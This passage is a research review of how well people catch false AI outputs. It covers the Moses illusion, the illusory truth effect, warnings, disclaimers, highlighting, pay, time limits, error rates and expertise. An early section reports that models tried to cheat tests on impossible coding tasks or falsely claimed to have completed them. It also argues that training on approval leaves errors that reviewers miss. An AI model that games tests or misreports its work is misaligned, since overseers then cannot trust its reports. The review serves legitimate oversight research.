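Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-training includes imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, and a model that has learnt to follow instructions may invent sources simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi had also predicted that invention would increase most on the questions that most encouraged it, but this did not happen. A direct test would have to change only the reward during training.

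### When AI systems do the research

The approval argument becomes more serious when reviewers cannot find out later that they were wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), applies the argument to plans for having AI systems do research on AI safety. It considers AI agents that are not trying to sabotage anything and whose research people use to decide whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to deploy.

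Some of this work, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to check. Other parts have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, a reviewer may have to decide how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback makes such research look correct to human judges. The mistakes that remain will then mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

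In an invented case, reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. An agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, so the reviewers miss 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, 24 in all. Further training on the reviewers' approval reduces the total to 60 errors, of which 20 are obvious and 40 subtle. The reviewers now miss 2 obvious errors and 32 subtle ones, so 34 errors get past review even though the agent makes fewer than before.

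To tell whether training makes errors more subtle, researchers would need to compare the errors in the agent's work before any review, at different stages of training. Finding mostly subtle errors after review would not show that training had made them subtle, because any review removes the obvious ones. Two thirds of the missed errors were already subtle before the further training.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but report no such measurements. They do cite examples of current models misrepresenting the models' own work. According to the developers' own reports, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models make errors that could mislead a reviewer, but they don't measure whether reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues say many such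 errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as the tasks become harder to verify.

They also give reasons that don't depend on approval. AI agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more work than people can review carefully.

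In many fields, later experiments or failures in use would expose the missed errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers studying very capable systems cannot rely on this, because the failure that exposes an error could be catastrophic. They propose experiments with tasks that experts can judge easily but other people cannot. Researchers could use the experts' answers to identify which errors the non-experts missed.

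## Do warnings reduce the error rate?

The easiest way to help people catch false outputs is to warn them that some outputs are false. ChatGPT displayed such a warning by September 2023. Warnings can also include how many errors to expect, what kind to look for, or where in the text they might be.

How much detail a warning gives limits what it can change. Someone who learns that one answer in five is wrong still doesn't know which one, and the obvious response is to become more suspicious of all five. That lowers the criterion for rejecting an answer but doesn't improve sensitivity, unless the suspicion makes readers use knowledge they would otherwise have neglected. Readers who know what kind of error to expect, such as invented references, can at least check the right things. Marking a doubtful passage gives them information about the claim itself, if the marks are accurate.

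### Warned readers still miss wrong words

Erickson and Mattson told people in the first Moses experiments that some questions might be faulty, but people still fell for about half of the faulty ones. Later experimenters gave more explicit warnings. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, told students to answer "can't say" to any question that had no answer if taken literally, and gave an example about a holiday on which people top a tree with a bunny rabbit. About half of the questions were distorted, and the correct response appeared on the screen after each answer. In the comparison conditions of five experiments, students still answered between 29% and 42% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong.

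Every student received the warning, so the experiments show what other kinds of help add to it but not how many errors the warning itself prevented. The d′ values below are averages of the students' individual scores.

| | Distorted questions rejected | Sound questions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions and watching for errors | 40% | 5% | 1.70 |
| Only watching for errors | 62% | 11% | 1.62 |
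| No capitals, first capitals experiment | 48% | 4% | 2.34 |
| Critical name in capitals | 62% | 9% | 2.23 |
| No capitals, second capitals experiment | 53% | 4% | 2.43 |
| Critical name in capitals | 66% | 6% | 2.54 |
| Unrelated question first | 47% | 4% | 2.46 |
| Question about the name first | 59% | 3% | 2.95 |

Students who only had to watch for errors flagged 62% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% for students who also had to answer. Most of this gap arose because the students who had to answer could say "don't know", and did so for 19% of the distorted questions, while the others could only choose "distorted" or "normal". The two groups missed practically the same share of errors, 38% and 37%. Those who only watched for errors also rejected more sound questions, so they were no better at telling distorted questions from sound ones. The experiment is therefore poor evidence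 that dedicated error-checkers miss fewer errors than people who are using the text.

Capitals marked correct and incorrect names alike in the questions. They reduced missed errors from 34% to 25% on average, but students again rejected more sound questions too. Sensitivity didn't change significantly as measured by d′, but it rose slightly in both experiments on A′, which doesn't assume bell curves. In the second experiment, the half of the students whose instructions mentioned the capitals did about as well as the other half. With only 36 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from mentioning the capitals.

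Kamas and colleagues helped students most without giving them any extra warning. Before some of the test questions, they asked about a fact specific to the name the students were about to see. "What sea did Moses part?" might come before the question about Moses and the Ark, and "How many sons did Noah have?" before the sound version. Students then missed 30% of the errors instead of 42%, without rejecting more sound questions. The gain in d′ narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the gain in A′ reached it. The students said afterwards that they hadn't noticed different types of question.

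A reminder of this kind could work for AI outputs. Before reading a report that mentions the "basilar ganglia", a doctor could answer a question about what the basilar artery supplies. The person who writes the question only needs to know which terms people easily confuse, not that the report is wrong. But nobody in the experiment had to read a whole page, and a rater could hardly answer a question beforehand about every term in a long output.

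The other kinds of help may still have small benefits. Kamas and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 500 students to detect sensitivity differences as small as those they observed, but they added that such differences would not have been very useful.

### Warnings about claims that people will see again

Research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe statements more if one has seen them before, compares warned people with unwarned ones, which the Moses experiments did not. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) had people read 36 trivia claims and later judge them together with 36 new ones. Half of the claims were false, for instance that biking is the first event in a triathlon. Before reading the claims, some participants were told that half were false. In two of the three experiments, others received this warning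 only just before they judged the claims.

| Experiment and warning | New claims accepted | Repeated claims accepted | Rise from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no warning | 51.2% | 70.1% | 19 points |
| 1: before reading | 51.3% | 60.2% | 9 points |
| 2: no warning | 47.9% | 78.5% | 31 points |
| 2: only before judging | 45.9% | 80.4% | 34 points |
| 2: before reading and before judging | 52.9% | 65.1% | 12 points |
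| 3: only before judging | 48.9% | 75.9% | 27 points |
| 3: before reading and before judging | 50.3% | 61.0% | 11 points |

A warning before reading cut the effect of repetition by at least half. In the first experiment, with 220 students, the warning still protected people three to six days later. A warning given only before the judgement made no difference in the second experiment, the only one that compared it with no warning. Jalbert and colleagues suggest that this is because people have already taken the claims in as true by then, and because being asked to judge a claim's truth already implies that it may be false.

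If the second reason is right, it limits how much warnings can help raters, because being asked to judge accuracy already tells them that some answers are wrong. A warning before reading should be more helpful to someone who is using an AI summary to write an email, because nothing in that task tells them to expect errors.

The third experiment, with 404 participants, also tested the wording of the warning. Half of the participants were told that "some" of the claims were false and the rest that "half" were, but this made no difference. This is weak evidence on whether people use information about how many errors to expect, because "half" was true and "some" was compatible with it. A better test would tell one group to expect 5% errors and another 50%, and would separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the actual error rate.

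The warnings did not consistently improve d′, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, across Jalbert and colleagues' three experiments. Among people warned that "half" of the claims were false, d′ for repeated claims was 0.22 when the warning came only before judging and below 0.1 when it also came before reading. So warned readers accepted fewer repeated falsehoods, but also fewer repeated truths. The warnings could hardly have helped people tell the claims apart, because the researchers had picked claims that between 35% and 65% of people believed, and most participants had no relevant knowledge that a warning could prompt them to use.

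Warned people gave repeated claims less credit for being familiar, but they accepted new claims about as often as unwarned people did, so this shift in the criterion was not general distrust. It helps a rater who sees the same claim in ten outputs from one model, because ten copies from one source are hardly better evidence than one.

*Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* found the same pattern and interprets it the same way, proposing that warnings make people more sceptical at first reading and so reduce how much repetition adds to a claim's credibility. It also found that participants gave more credence to claims they knew nothing about when these appeared among blatantly true statements than among blatantly false ones. This held for both new and repeated claims, with or without a warning. If every sentence a reader can check in an AI answer is accurate, the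 one they can't check may therefore seem more credible. A few obvious errors would have the opposite effect, and would probably make readers doubt the true sentences as well.

### Warnings that come too late

Late warnings may also be less effective because reading a false statement can change what people remember. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which each question people first saw contained the right name, the wrong name or no name. In a later knowledge check, people gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it in the question, and about 3% of the time otherwise. For the half of the questions that fooled people most, the rates were 21.5% and about 5%. Some people who could have caught the error before reading the question may have been unable to correct it minutes later.

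Studies of political news have found similar results. *Fake Claims of Fake News* found that valid warnings given after people had read misleading news helped them slightly to discard the false information. When the researchers wrongly labelled accurate news as misleading, people discarded true information and remembered the news less well. The paper calls this the tainted truth effect. A blanket warning sent afterwards, such as an email telling all users that last week's summaries contained errors, could have the same effect on the summaries that were accurate.

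A disclaimer printed below a chatbot's answer may also come late if the reader finishes the answer before seeing it. Regular users will have seen the disclaimer in earlier sessions, but they may not have it in mind when they start to read.

A more detailed explanation can partly make up for late timing. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told people about the effect of repetition and asked them to prevent it. In their first experiment, they instructed people to consider whether a statement had already appeared in the study. According to Jalbert and colleagues, warnings given just before judging reduced the effect only when they included a detailed explanation with specific advice. *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, a conference abstract by Nadarevic and Ziegler, describes both the 2016 study and a 2020 study by Calio and colleagues as having had limited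 success, since warned people reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

A person who follows the advice and marks down every familiar-looking statement will also mark down familiar truths, so the advice would probably shift the criterion more than sensitivity. Mattavelli and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Unkelbach and Greifeneder in which the effect of repetition persisted even when people had advice from reliable sources about individual statements.

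### Explaining how the error arises

Some wrong answers come with a feeling of sudden insight. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) produced this feeling with anagrams in *The illusion of insight*. Their task uses related words to bring an idea to mind, then presents an anagram that looks like a word connected with that idea but has a different solution. Many people have an "Aha!" moment about the wrong word.

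In a preregistered experiment with 255 people, some received a simple warning, some a detailed explanation of how the task would deceive them, and some no warning. The simple warning didn't reduce false insights, and the detailed explanation reduced them only slightly compared with no warning. This fits what Nadarevic and Aßfalg found for repetition, and it is rather discouraging, because few real readers will get such a precise account of how they are about to be fooled. A count of false insights also doesn't measure whether the explanation made people doubt their correct solutions, so it is unclear whether they became more discerning or only more hesitant.

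People produced the wrong anagram solutions themselves, which isn't the case with AI answers. A closer parallel is an explanation that makes a wrong answer "click", such as a chatbot's defense of the tempting solution to a puzzle. A useful warning would describe the mechanism, for example that the model will write an equally smooth justification for whichever answer it has given. It is not known whether this would lower the error rate by more than the small amount seen with anagrams.

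### Disclaimers beside AI answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a disclaimer like those chatbots carry. In January 2024, 419 Americans recruited online each read 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Six answers were true. The researchers had instructed the model to add subtle fabrications to another six and substantial ones to the rest. In one example, Napoleon's height is 5 feet 6.5 inches in the true answer, 5 feet 4 inches in the subtle fabrication and 7 feet 2 inches in the substantial one.

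About half of the participants saw a line with every answer warning that responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. In the table, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as accepting the answer, 3 as being unsure, and 1 or 2 as rejecting it. The d′ values are calculated from these overall rejection rates, as if all participants were one rater.

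| | True answers | Subtly false | Substantially false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no warning | 72.5% | 50.1% | 27.3% |
| Accepted, warning | 72.1% | 45.8% | 22.7% |
| Unsure, no warning | 18.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| Unsure, warning | 19.9% | 22.5% | 19.9% |
| Rejected, no warning | 8.6% | 25.3% | 48.4% |
| Rejected, warning | 8.0% | 31.8% | 57.4% |
| d′, no warning | | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| d′, warning | | 0.93 | 1.59 |

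Warned participants rejected more false answers without rejecting more true ones, which a shift in criterion alone would not produce. This is the best result for a general warning so far. But a third to a half of the extra rejections reflect fewer "unsure" ratings rather than fewer acceptances. Counting "unsure" as a rejection may better match the choice of a rater who can only approve or not approve. With that scoring, d′ rises only from 0.60 to 0.69 for the subtle errors and from 1.20 to 1.33 for the substantial ones. The false-acceptance rate fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, and warned participants still accepted nearly half of the subtly false answers.

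Sensitivity probably improved here, and not in the experiments on repetition, because the false answers contained signs of error that readers could notice. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants what made them judge an answer false, 71% mentioned claims that couldn't be verified, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. A suspicious reader can find such signs in an answer about a seven-foot Napoleon, but not in a trivia claim about sea urchins. On this reading, the warning made people use knowledge they had been neglecting. The study can't confirm that, because Nahar and colleagues deliberately didn't ask participants what they knew. They thought the question would make both groups more attentive to accuracy and so reduce the effect of the warning.

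The unwarned group also had some warning. Everyone had to rate the accuracy of every answer, and according to the paper's ethics statement, participants were fully informed that the texts were machine-generated and could include hallucinated content. If they learned this before the task, the experiment tested only the effect of adding a constant reminder to an earlier notice. A disclaimer might then have a larger effect on readers who start with no warning.

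Other features of the study probably make the disclaimer look more effective than it is. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was usually justified. A chatbot user sees the same warning with thousands of answers, most of them acceptable, and has good reason to stop reading it. Participants spent only about 13 minutes on the 18 answers, too little time to start ignoring the warning. The false answers were also deliberately fabricated, often with an exciting twist that a model's unprompted errors usually lack.

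Nahar and colleagues expected the results to hold for later models because an earlier comparison of different sizes of GPT-2 had found diminishing gains in credibility as the models got larger. That comparison is weak evidence about systems several generations later. The finding is better read as evidence about errors that leave visible traces than about chatbots in 2026.

The study also recorded whether people clicked "like" or "dislike", buttons modelled on ChatGPT's, which collect feedback for improving the model. With the warning, dislikes rose from 25% to 30% for subtly false answers and from 44% to 52% for substantially false ones, and stayed at 10% for true ones. Likes fell a little for both kinds of false answer, but the warning's overall effect on likes was not statistically significant. Warned participants still liked 49% of the subtly false answers. If a developer trained a model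 on such clicks, the warning would only slightly reduce the reward for falsehoods.

People who already know that chatbots make things up also learn little from a general disclaimer. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, conducted from December 2024 to January 2025, 82% of chatbot users said they were familiar with hallucinations. Knowing about the problem evidently doesn't make everyone check. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI outputs without verifying their accuracy.

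A concrete example may affect people more than a general statement. The survey showed participants a hallucinated answer, and some who hadn't known about the problem seem to have lost trust immediately. One wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now made them feel insecure, which is a large change in the criterion because it applies to past true answers as well as false ones. But these are self-reports from survey volunteers, and nobody tested whether they caught more errors afterwards. About half of the users said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust at all, while 11% said they deliberately adjusted it to the situation, for example by trusting the model less in important decisions.

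### Marking the doubtful claim

A statement such as "I am not sure about this date" is a warning about one particular claim. It can improve a reader's sensitivity even if the reader knows nothing about the date, because it passes on information from the model. But in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, an unsure tone helped people only when it matched the model's internal confidence.

Highlighting doubtful passages works in the same way, and it can also do harm. Suppose a reader without highlights rejects 50% of false claims and 10% of true ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well the reader tells true claims from false ones) of about 1.28. Suppose also that highlights make the reader more suspicious of marked claims and less suspicious of unmarked ones, but leave d′ the same for both. If the reader now rejects 30% of the true marked claims, they reject 78% of the false marked ones.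 If they reject 5% of the true unmarked claims, they reject only 36% of the false unmarked ones, down from 50% without highlights.

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false. An accurate warning system marks 14 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones. A useless one marks 20 claims at random, 4 of them false and 16 true.

| | No highlights | Accurate highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, of 20 | 10 | 7 | about 11 |
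| True claims rejected, of 80 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall d′ | about 1.3 | about 1.8 | about 1.1 |

With accurate highlights, the reader accepts fewer false claims and rejects fewer true ones. With random highlights, the reader accepts more false claims than with none, because the extra suspicion falls mostly on true claims and the reader is less suspicious of false claims that aren't highlighted. The reader doubts highlighted true claims just as people doubted accurate news stories that researchers wrongly labelled as misleading.

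Even with the accurate system, the reader accepts 64% of the false claims it fails to mark, compared with 50% of false claims when there were no highlights. More than half of the false claims the reader accepts are unmarked. Researchers who study warning labels on news call a related effect the implied truth effect: when some false stories are labeled, people tend to take the lack of a label as a sign that a story is accurate. A designer could try to prevent this by telling readers how many errors the system usually misses, which would be another warning about frequency.

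Highlighting every name, number and date in an AI answer would probably work like the capitals in the Moses experiments, mostly making readers reject more claims, both true and false. To do better, a system has to highlight false claims more often than true ones.

The gain in the invented case also depends on the highlighting system and the reader making independent mistakes. If the system found only errors that the reader would catch anyway, such as a claim that Napoleon was seven feet tall, overall d′ would rise by less than the table shows. Subtle errors would stay unmarked, and the reader would check them less carefully than before.

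## Do pay, time and more frequent errors help?

People usually lose nothing when they miss an error in a trivia experiment, so they may not be trying very hard. If so, paying them for accuracy should help, and giving them more time might too. More frequent errors could also help, because someone who keeps finding errors has a reason to keep looking.

### Paying people to catch errors

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested pay in the last two of four experiments, which had 914 participants in all. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. The options for the Moses question were "two", a wrong number, "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that "can't say" was the correct response to a question with no answer.

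Nobody earned money for accuracy in the first two experiments. In the first, 98 German students gave the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions. In the second, 200 American online workers did so for 52.6%. The American participants also took a knowledge check at the end, in which they supplied 73% of the correct terms. Leaving out the questions whose correct term a person didn't know lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%. (The starting figure is above 52.6% because it ignores unusually slow responses, which Speckmann and Unkelbach had discarded.)

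In the third experiment, all 315 students received €4 for taking part. One group could earn nothing more, a second won 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each wrong one, and a third won or lost 30 cents. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. The fourth experiment repeated this with 298 students but changed the answer "can't say" to "This question can't be answered in this form", in case people had taken "can't say" to mean "I don't know".

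| Average per person | No bonus | Up to €6 | Up to €12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: illusory answers, of 20 | 9.58 | 8.93 | 8.05 |
| Experiment 4: illusory answers, of 20 | 8.24 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| Both: illusory answers, of 20 | 8.92 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
| Both: distorted questions rejected, of 20 | 8.75 | 8.96 | 9.13 |
| Both: sound questions rejected, of 20 | 2.22 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Both: "don't know", of 40 | 3.37 | 4.19 | 4.43 |
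| Both: correct responses, of 40 | 24.46 | 24.49 | 24.61 |

In the third experiment, the larger bonus reduced illusory answers by 16%. The researchers had recruited the full sample because the first 150 students did not show the predicted trend. In the fourth experiment, the reduction was 9% and not statistically significant. The reduction was significant in the combined data but came to only about one answer in 20, and Speckmann and Unkelbach estimate that each illusory answer avoided cost them about €4.

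Of the 1.14 illusory answers that the larger bonus removed, about a third became correct rejections and more than half became "don't know". If "don't know" also counts as rejecting the question, students with the larger bonus rejected 57.5% of distorted questions, compared with 52.5% without it, but they also rejected more of the sound ones (21.3%, compared with 19.2%). They were barely better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, with a d′ of about 0.99 compared with 0.93.

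The bonus scheme helps explain this. A student who thinks "two" has a 70% chance of being right expects to gain 12 cents by answering (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30) and nothing by skipping. Skipping is the better choice only when confidence is below 50%. In the experiments by Beucler and colleagues, people who fell for the illusion were more than 70% confident on average, even when they had to hurry. Doubling both the reward and the penalty would not change the 50% threshold. Raising only the penalty, to 90 cents, would move it to 75%, but students would also skip more sound questions.

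Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that the illusion comes from partial matching and that a wish to save effort is not the main cause. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out laziness altogether. All the students knew that some questions were unanswerable, so even the unpaid group may have been reading fairly carefully. The €12 payment is also small compared with what can depend on a medical report.

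The new label in the fourth experiment may have helped about as much as the money. Students gave an average of 8.85 illusory answers in the third experiment and 7.77 in the fourth. They rejected 8.5 distorted questions in the third and 9.4 in the fourth, and still rejected only about 2.2 sound ones. Students were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, designers of rating forms can easily give the "reject" option a clear name.

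Employers can pay raters for accuracy only on outputs that someone has already checked by other means. Trivia experiments avoid this problem because the researchers already know the answers, but employers often hire raters to find out which outputs are false. Paying raters for agreeing with one another needs no answer key, but it can reward shared mistakes. If four of five raters overlook the error "basilar ganglia", the one who catches it loses the bonus.

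### Pay and repeated claims

Money does even less against the illusory truth effect. *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect* (Speckmann, 2022) reports that paying people for correct judgements did not reduce the effect of repetition. In the experiment, 321 students read trivia statements, then judged them together with new ones. Two of the three groups could earn up to €6 or €12. Overall, students called 63% of repeated statements true and 51% of new ones. Repetition raised acceptance by about 12 percentage points in the paid groups and 13 in the unpaid group, a difference too small to rely on.

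The paid students seem to have tried harder, spending about 4.3 seconds on each judgement while the others spent 3.8. But they judged only 51% to 52% of the statements correctly, compared with 52.5% for the unpaid students. Most students evidently knew too little about the statements for searching their memory longer to help.

The experiment may also have left little for pay to improve. Before reading, all the students learned that half of the statements were false, and a similar early warning worked for Jalbert and colleagues. The 13-point effect of repetition is close to the effect in Jalbert's warned groups. The students also learned the exact terms of the bonus only after reading the statements. Offering money before the first reading might help more, although people who expect to judge accuracy are already partly protected.

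Speckmann's dissertation also covers experiments that combined pay with advice, and one that used statements about COVID-19 because these mattered to people personally during the pandemic. No attempt to motivate people weakened either illusion more than slightly. Speckmann suggests combining motivation with lessons in how to avoid the errors, since people who want to do better may not know how.

### Time limits

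Extra time helps more with puzzles that people have to work out than with Moses questions. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of such puzzles, including the one about the bat and the ball. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin report in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* that making people wait boosts deliberation on this test and that time pressure hinders it. On Moses questions, participants in Beucler and colleagues' experiments caught more distortions with unlimited time, but most of those who had been fooled at first stayed fooled.

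Time seems to matter little when people judge single trivia statements. In three experiments with 317 German students, some had to answer "true" or "false" within about a second of the end of each statement, while others had no time limit. Repetition raised acceptance by 0.45 standard deviations under time pressure and 0.54 without it, so hurrying did not make people rely more on familiarity. Hurried students were also no worse at telling true statements from false ones, even when the statements were easy enough for them to know the answer. In one experiment, they were slightly more willing to say "true" (56% compared with 52%).

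These deadlines restricted only the last step, because the students could already think while they read or listened. Raters work under limits of minutes, which can be too short for them to read the material. In Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment, raters could read only about a fifth of a passage in their three minutes. If the sentence that contradicts a false answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the passage, a rater who reads from the top would reach it 20% of the time in three minutes and 40% in six. Raters who search for key words would do better.

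After 15 minutes, the rater in this calculation has read everything and could use more time only to reread or think further. The gain may be as modest as it was with the Moses questions. At 15 minutes per answer, a rater also judges only 32 answers in an eight-hour day, instead of 160 at three minutes each. Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same three minutes, so their experiment cannot show how many false answers raters would have caught with a longer limit.

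### When errors are rare

Bottoms and colleagues varied how common the distorted questions were. People overlooked many of the errors, but they caught a larger share when errors were more common. Research on visual search, such as screening luggage X-rays for weapons, has similarly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

A higher catch rate doesn't by itself show whether frequent errors make people more discerning or only more suspicious. Greater suspicion would be a sensible response. Suppose that a share p of outputs is false, and that accepting a false output is as bad as rejecting a true one. A rater should then reject an output only if its level of suspiciousness is at least (1 − p)/p times as common among false outputs as among true ones. That threshold is 1 when half the outputs are false and 19 when 5% are, so a rater needs much stronger grounds for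 rejecting an output when errors are rare.

The following invented rater always has a d′ of 1.5, follows this rule exactly and judges 1,000 outputs from each of three models.

| | 50% false | 20% false | 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False outputs caught | 387 of 500 (77%) | 86 of 200 (43%) | 6 of 50 (11%) |
| False outputs accepted | 113 | 114 | 44 |
| True outputs rejected | 113 | 38 | 3 |
| All outputs judged correctly | 77% | 85% | 95% |

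The model with 20% false outputs makes 300 fewer errors than the one with 50%, yet just as many get past the rater. With the best model, fewer errors get through, but the rater contributes almost nothing, because accepting every output unread would also be right 95% of the time. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the rater had improved.

Real raters don't know the error rate and won't adjust this precisely. They might adjust less, or they might get bored and become less sensitive. The direction of the shift is still a reason to doubt that acceptance rates from experiments apply to better models. Palod and colleagues made half of the AI answers wrong, and Nahar and colleagues made two thirds wrong. Raters who see one false answer in 20 will probably accept a larger share of the false ones than those participants did. We can't tell how much larger by comparing the two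 studies, because they also differed in their questions, participants and kinds of error. A direct test would put the same false outputs in batches with different error rates, then measure how often raters accepted them and how often they rejected true outputs.

An employer can counter the shift by changing the penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty for accepting a falsehood is 19 times the penalty for rejecting a truth, a rater's best rule at an error rate of 5% is the same as it would be with equal penalties at 50%. The hypothetical rater would then catch 39 of the 50 false outputs but also reject 215 of the 950 true ones. Someone would have to recheck 254 outputs to find 39 errors, which may be acceptable for medical reports but unreasonable for restaurant recommendations.

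Another option is to plant outputs that the employer knows to be false. Adding 188 of them to a batch of 1,000 with 50 real errors would raise the share of false outputs to 20%. A rater who adjusted fully to the higher share would catch about 22 of the real errors instead of 6, but would also reject 45 true outputs instead of 3 and have about a fifth more work. Because the employer already knows the planted outputs are false, it could also pay raters for accuracy on them. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, however, or raters would learn to spot them and accept everything else.

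### What missed errors do to memory

Planting errors carries a risk, because people can absorb the errors they miss. In Bottoms and colleagues' experiments, people who had failed to notice an error were more likely to use it later to answer a general knowledge question, even when they had known the correct fact beforehand. For example, someone who misses "Moses" in the question about the Ark might later answer "Moses" when asked who took the animals aboard. A rater who misses a false claim may therefore be less able to catch it the next time. Employers who plant errors should tell raters afterwards which claims were false and what the correct ones are.

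The damage to memory also distorts measurements of the illusion. Suppose 80 of 100 people know that Noah built the Ark, and 40 of those 80 miss the error about Moses, so the true rate of knowledge neglect is 50%. If 4 of the 40 then answer "Moses" in a final knowledge check, the experimenter wrongly classes them as never having known, and counts 36 missed errors among 76 people, or 47%. Bottoms and colleagues therefore argue that the usual analyses underestimate the illusion.

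For this reason, Speckmann and Unkelbach's figure of 52%, which excludes questions that people failed in a check at the end, may be slightly too low. Beucler and colleagues cite this problem and fatigue as limits of such checks.

### Do other mistakes make readers more careful?

Planted typing errors would leave no false facts in anyone's memory, but they may not make people read more closely. In three studies, Hsu and Kaiser (2025, *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*) added a second mistake, such as a typo or a missing word, to material that already contained a wrong meaning. The second mistake distracted people from the wrong meaning. Hsu and Kaiser found no clear evidence that noticing the added mistake led to deeper processing, and they suggest that shallow processing may be people's default.

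This is consistent with the finding that people catch more errors when errors are common. Bottoms and colleagues increased the number of distorted questions, which gave participants more reason to look for wrong facts. A typo gives readers something else to look for, which competes with the false claim for their attention and doesn't help them find it.

Raters who correct spelling, style and facts in one pass may therefore miss false claims that they would catch if they checked only facts. Separate passes might avoid this, although Hsu and Kaiser did not test them. Current models make few typing errors, so raters of their raw outputs will seldom face this distraction. It is more likely to affect people who check hastily edited AI text or machine transcripts full of small errors.

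## Does domain expertise protect?

More pay or time can't give readers knowledge they lack. A neurologist who reads about the "basilar ganglia" already knows that the right name is "basal ganglia", and expertise may help in two other ways. The right name probably comes to mind faster for a neurologist than for a student who learnt it last year. Neurologists may also have checking habits, such as comparing each finding in a report with the scan. The difference between knowledge and habits matters to anyone who hires raters, because people outside a field could adopt the habits without spending years acquiring the knowledge.

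### Specialists and errors in their own field

Many psychologists assumed that knowledge neglect affects only weakly held facts. In 1990, Reder and Cleeremans predicted that people with biblical training would not fall for the Moses question. If they were right, specialists could rely on their own reading within their speciality.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested the assumption with graduate students in biology and history, who answered questions from both fields while watching for errors. One biology question said that water contains "two atoms of helium" and asked how many oxygen atoms it has. One history question asked in which US state the forty-niners, the prospectors of the California gold rush, were searching for oil.

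The biologists were less likely than the historians to answer distorted biology questions, and the reverse was true for history, according to an article republished by Brewminate. The advantage therefore came from something specific to each field, since a group that simply read more carefully would have caught more errors in both.

The students still missed many errors in fields they had studied for years. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (in *The Psychology of Learning and Motivation*, ed. Ross, 2016) say that even the experts missed about one third of the errors. The Duke undergraduates whom Vanderbilt University describes missed 41%, about eight points more, but they answered different questions, so the gap is a poor measure of what expertise adds.

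Cantor and Marsh also tested whether the experts had skipped over the wrong words, by bolding and underlining the key concepts. Experts still fell for the illusion, and the formatting helped them no more than it helped people from the other field. An expert who accepts an underlined "helium" has probably seen the word but failed to compare it properly with memory. Cantor and Marsh conclude that experts sometimes use the same shortcut as everyone else.

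The examples suggest that knowledge was only part of the biologists' advantage. Most history graduates learnt at school that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, so both groups probably had the answer to questions like that one in memory. The biologists may have done better on these because they thought of hydrogen more readily or were used to reading chemical formulas closely. On more specialised biology questions, the historians may never have known the answer. The comparison between fields combines these effects, so it can't show how much each contributed.

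Graduate students are also still developing their expertise. A biologist with 30 years' experience might catch more errors, or might read familiar material faster and catch fewer.

### Why a larger store of knowledge may not help

An earlier experiment by Marsh and Fazio (2006) compared well-known facts with obscure ones. Participants read stories one sentence at a time and pressed a key whenever they noticed an error. A story might mention someone paddling around "the largest ocean, the Atlantic", name the Pacific correctly, or mention the largest ocean without naming it. In an earlier survey, an average of 70% of people had correctly answered questions about the well-known facts, compared with 15% for the obscure ones. Marsh and colleagues report the share of sentences that readers flagged as errors. The d′ values below are calculated from those shares, treating all the readers as one rater.

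| | Well-known facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer named: flagged | 35% | 31% |
| Correct answer named: flagged | 17% | 26% |
| No answer named: flagged | 26% | 17% |
| d′, wrong answers against correct ones | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| d′, wrong answers against sentences with no answer | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Marsh and colleagues point out that readers caught about a third of the errors whether the facts were well known or obscure. But readers wrongly flagged fewer correct answers when the facts were well known, so they were better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. This would help a rater who had to approve or reject sentences that all name an answer. The sentences with no answer complicate this interpretation, because readers flagged more of them when the facts were well known, and it is hard to see why knowledge would do that. The experiment suggests at most a modest benefit from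 ordinary knowledge.

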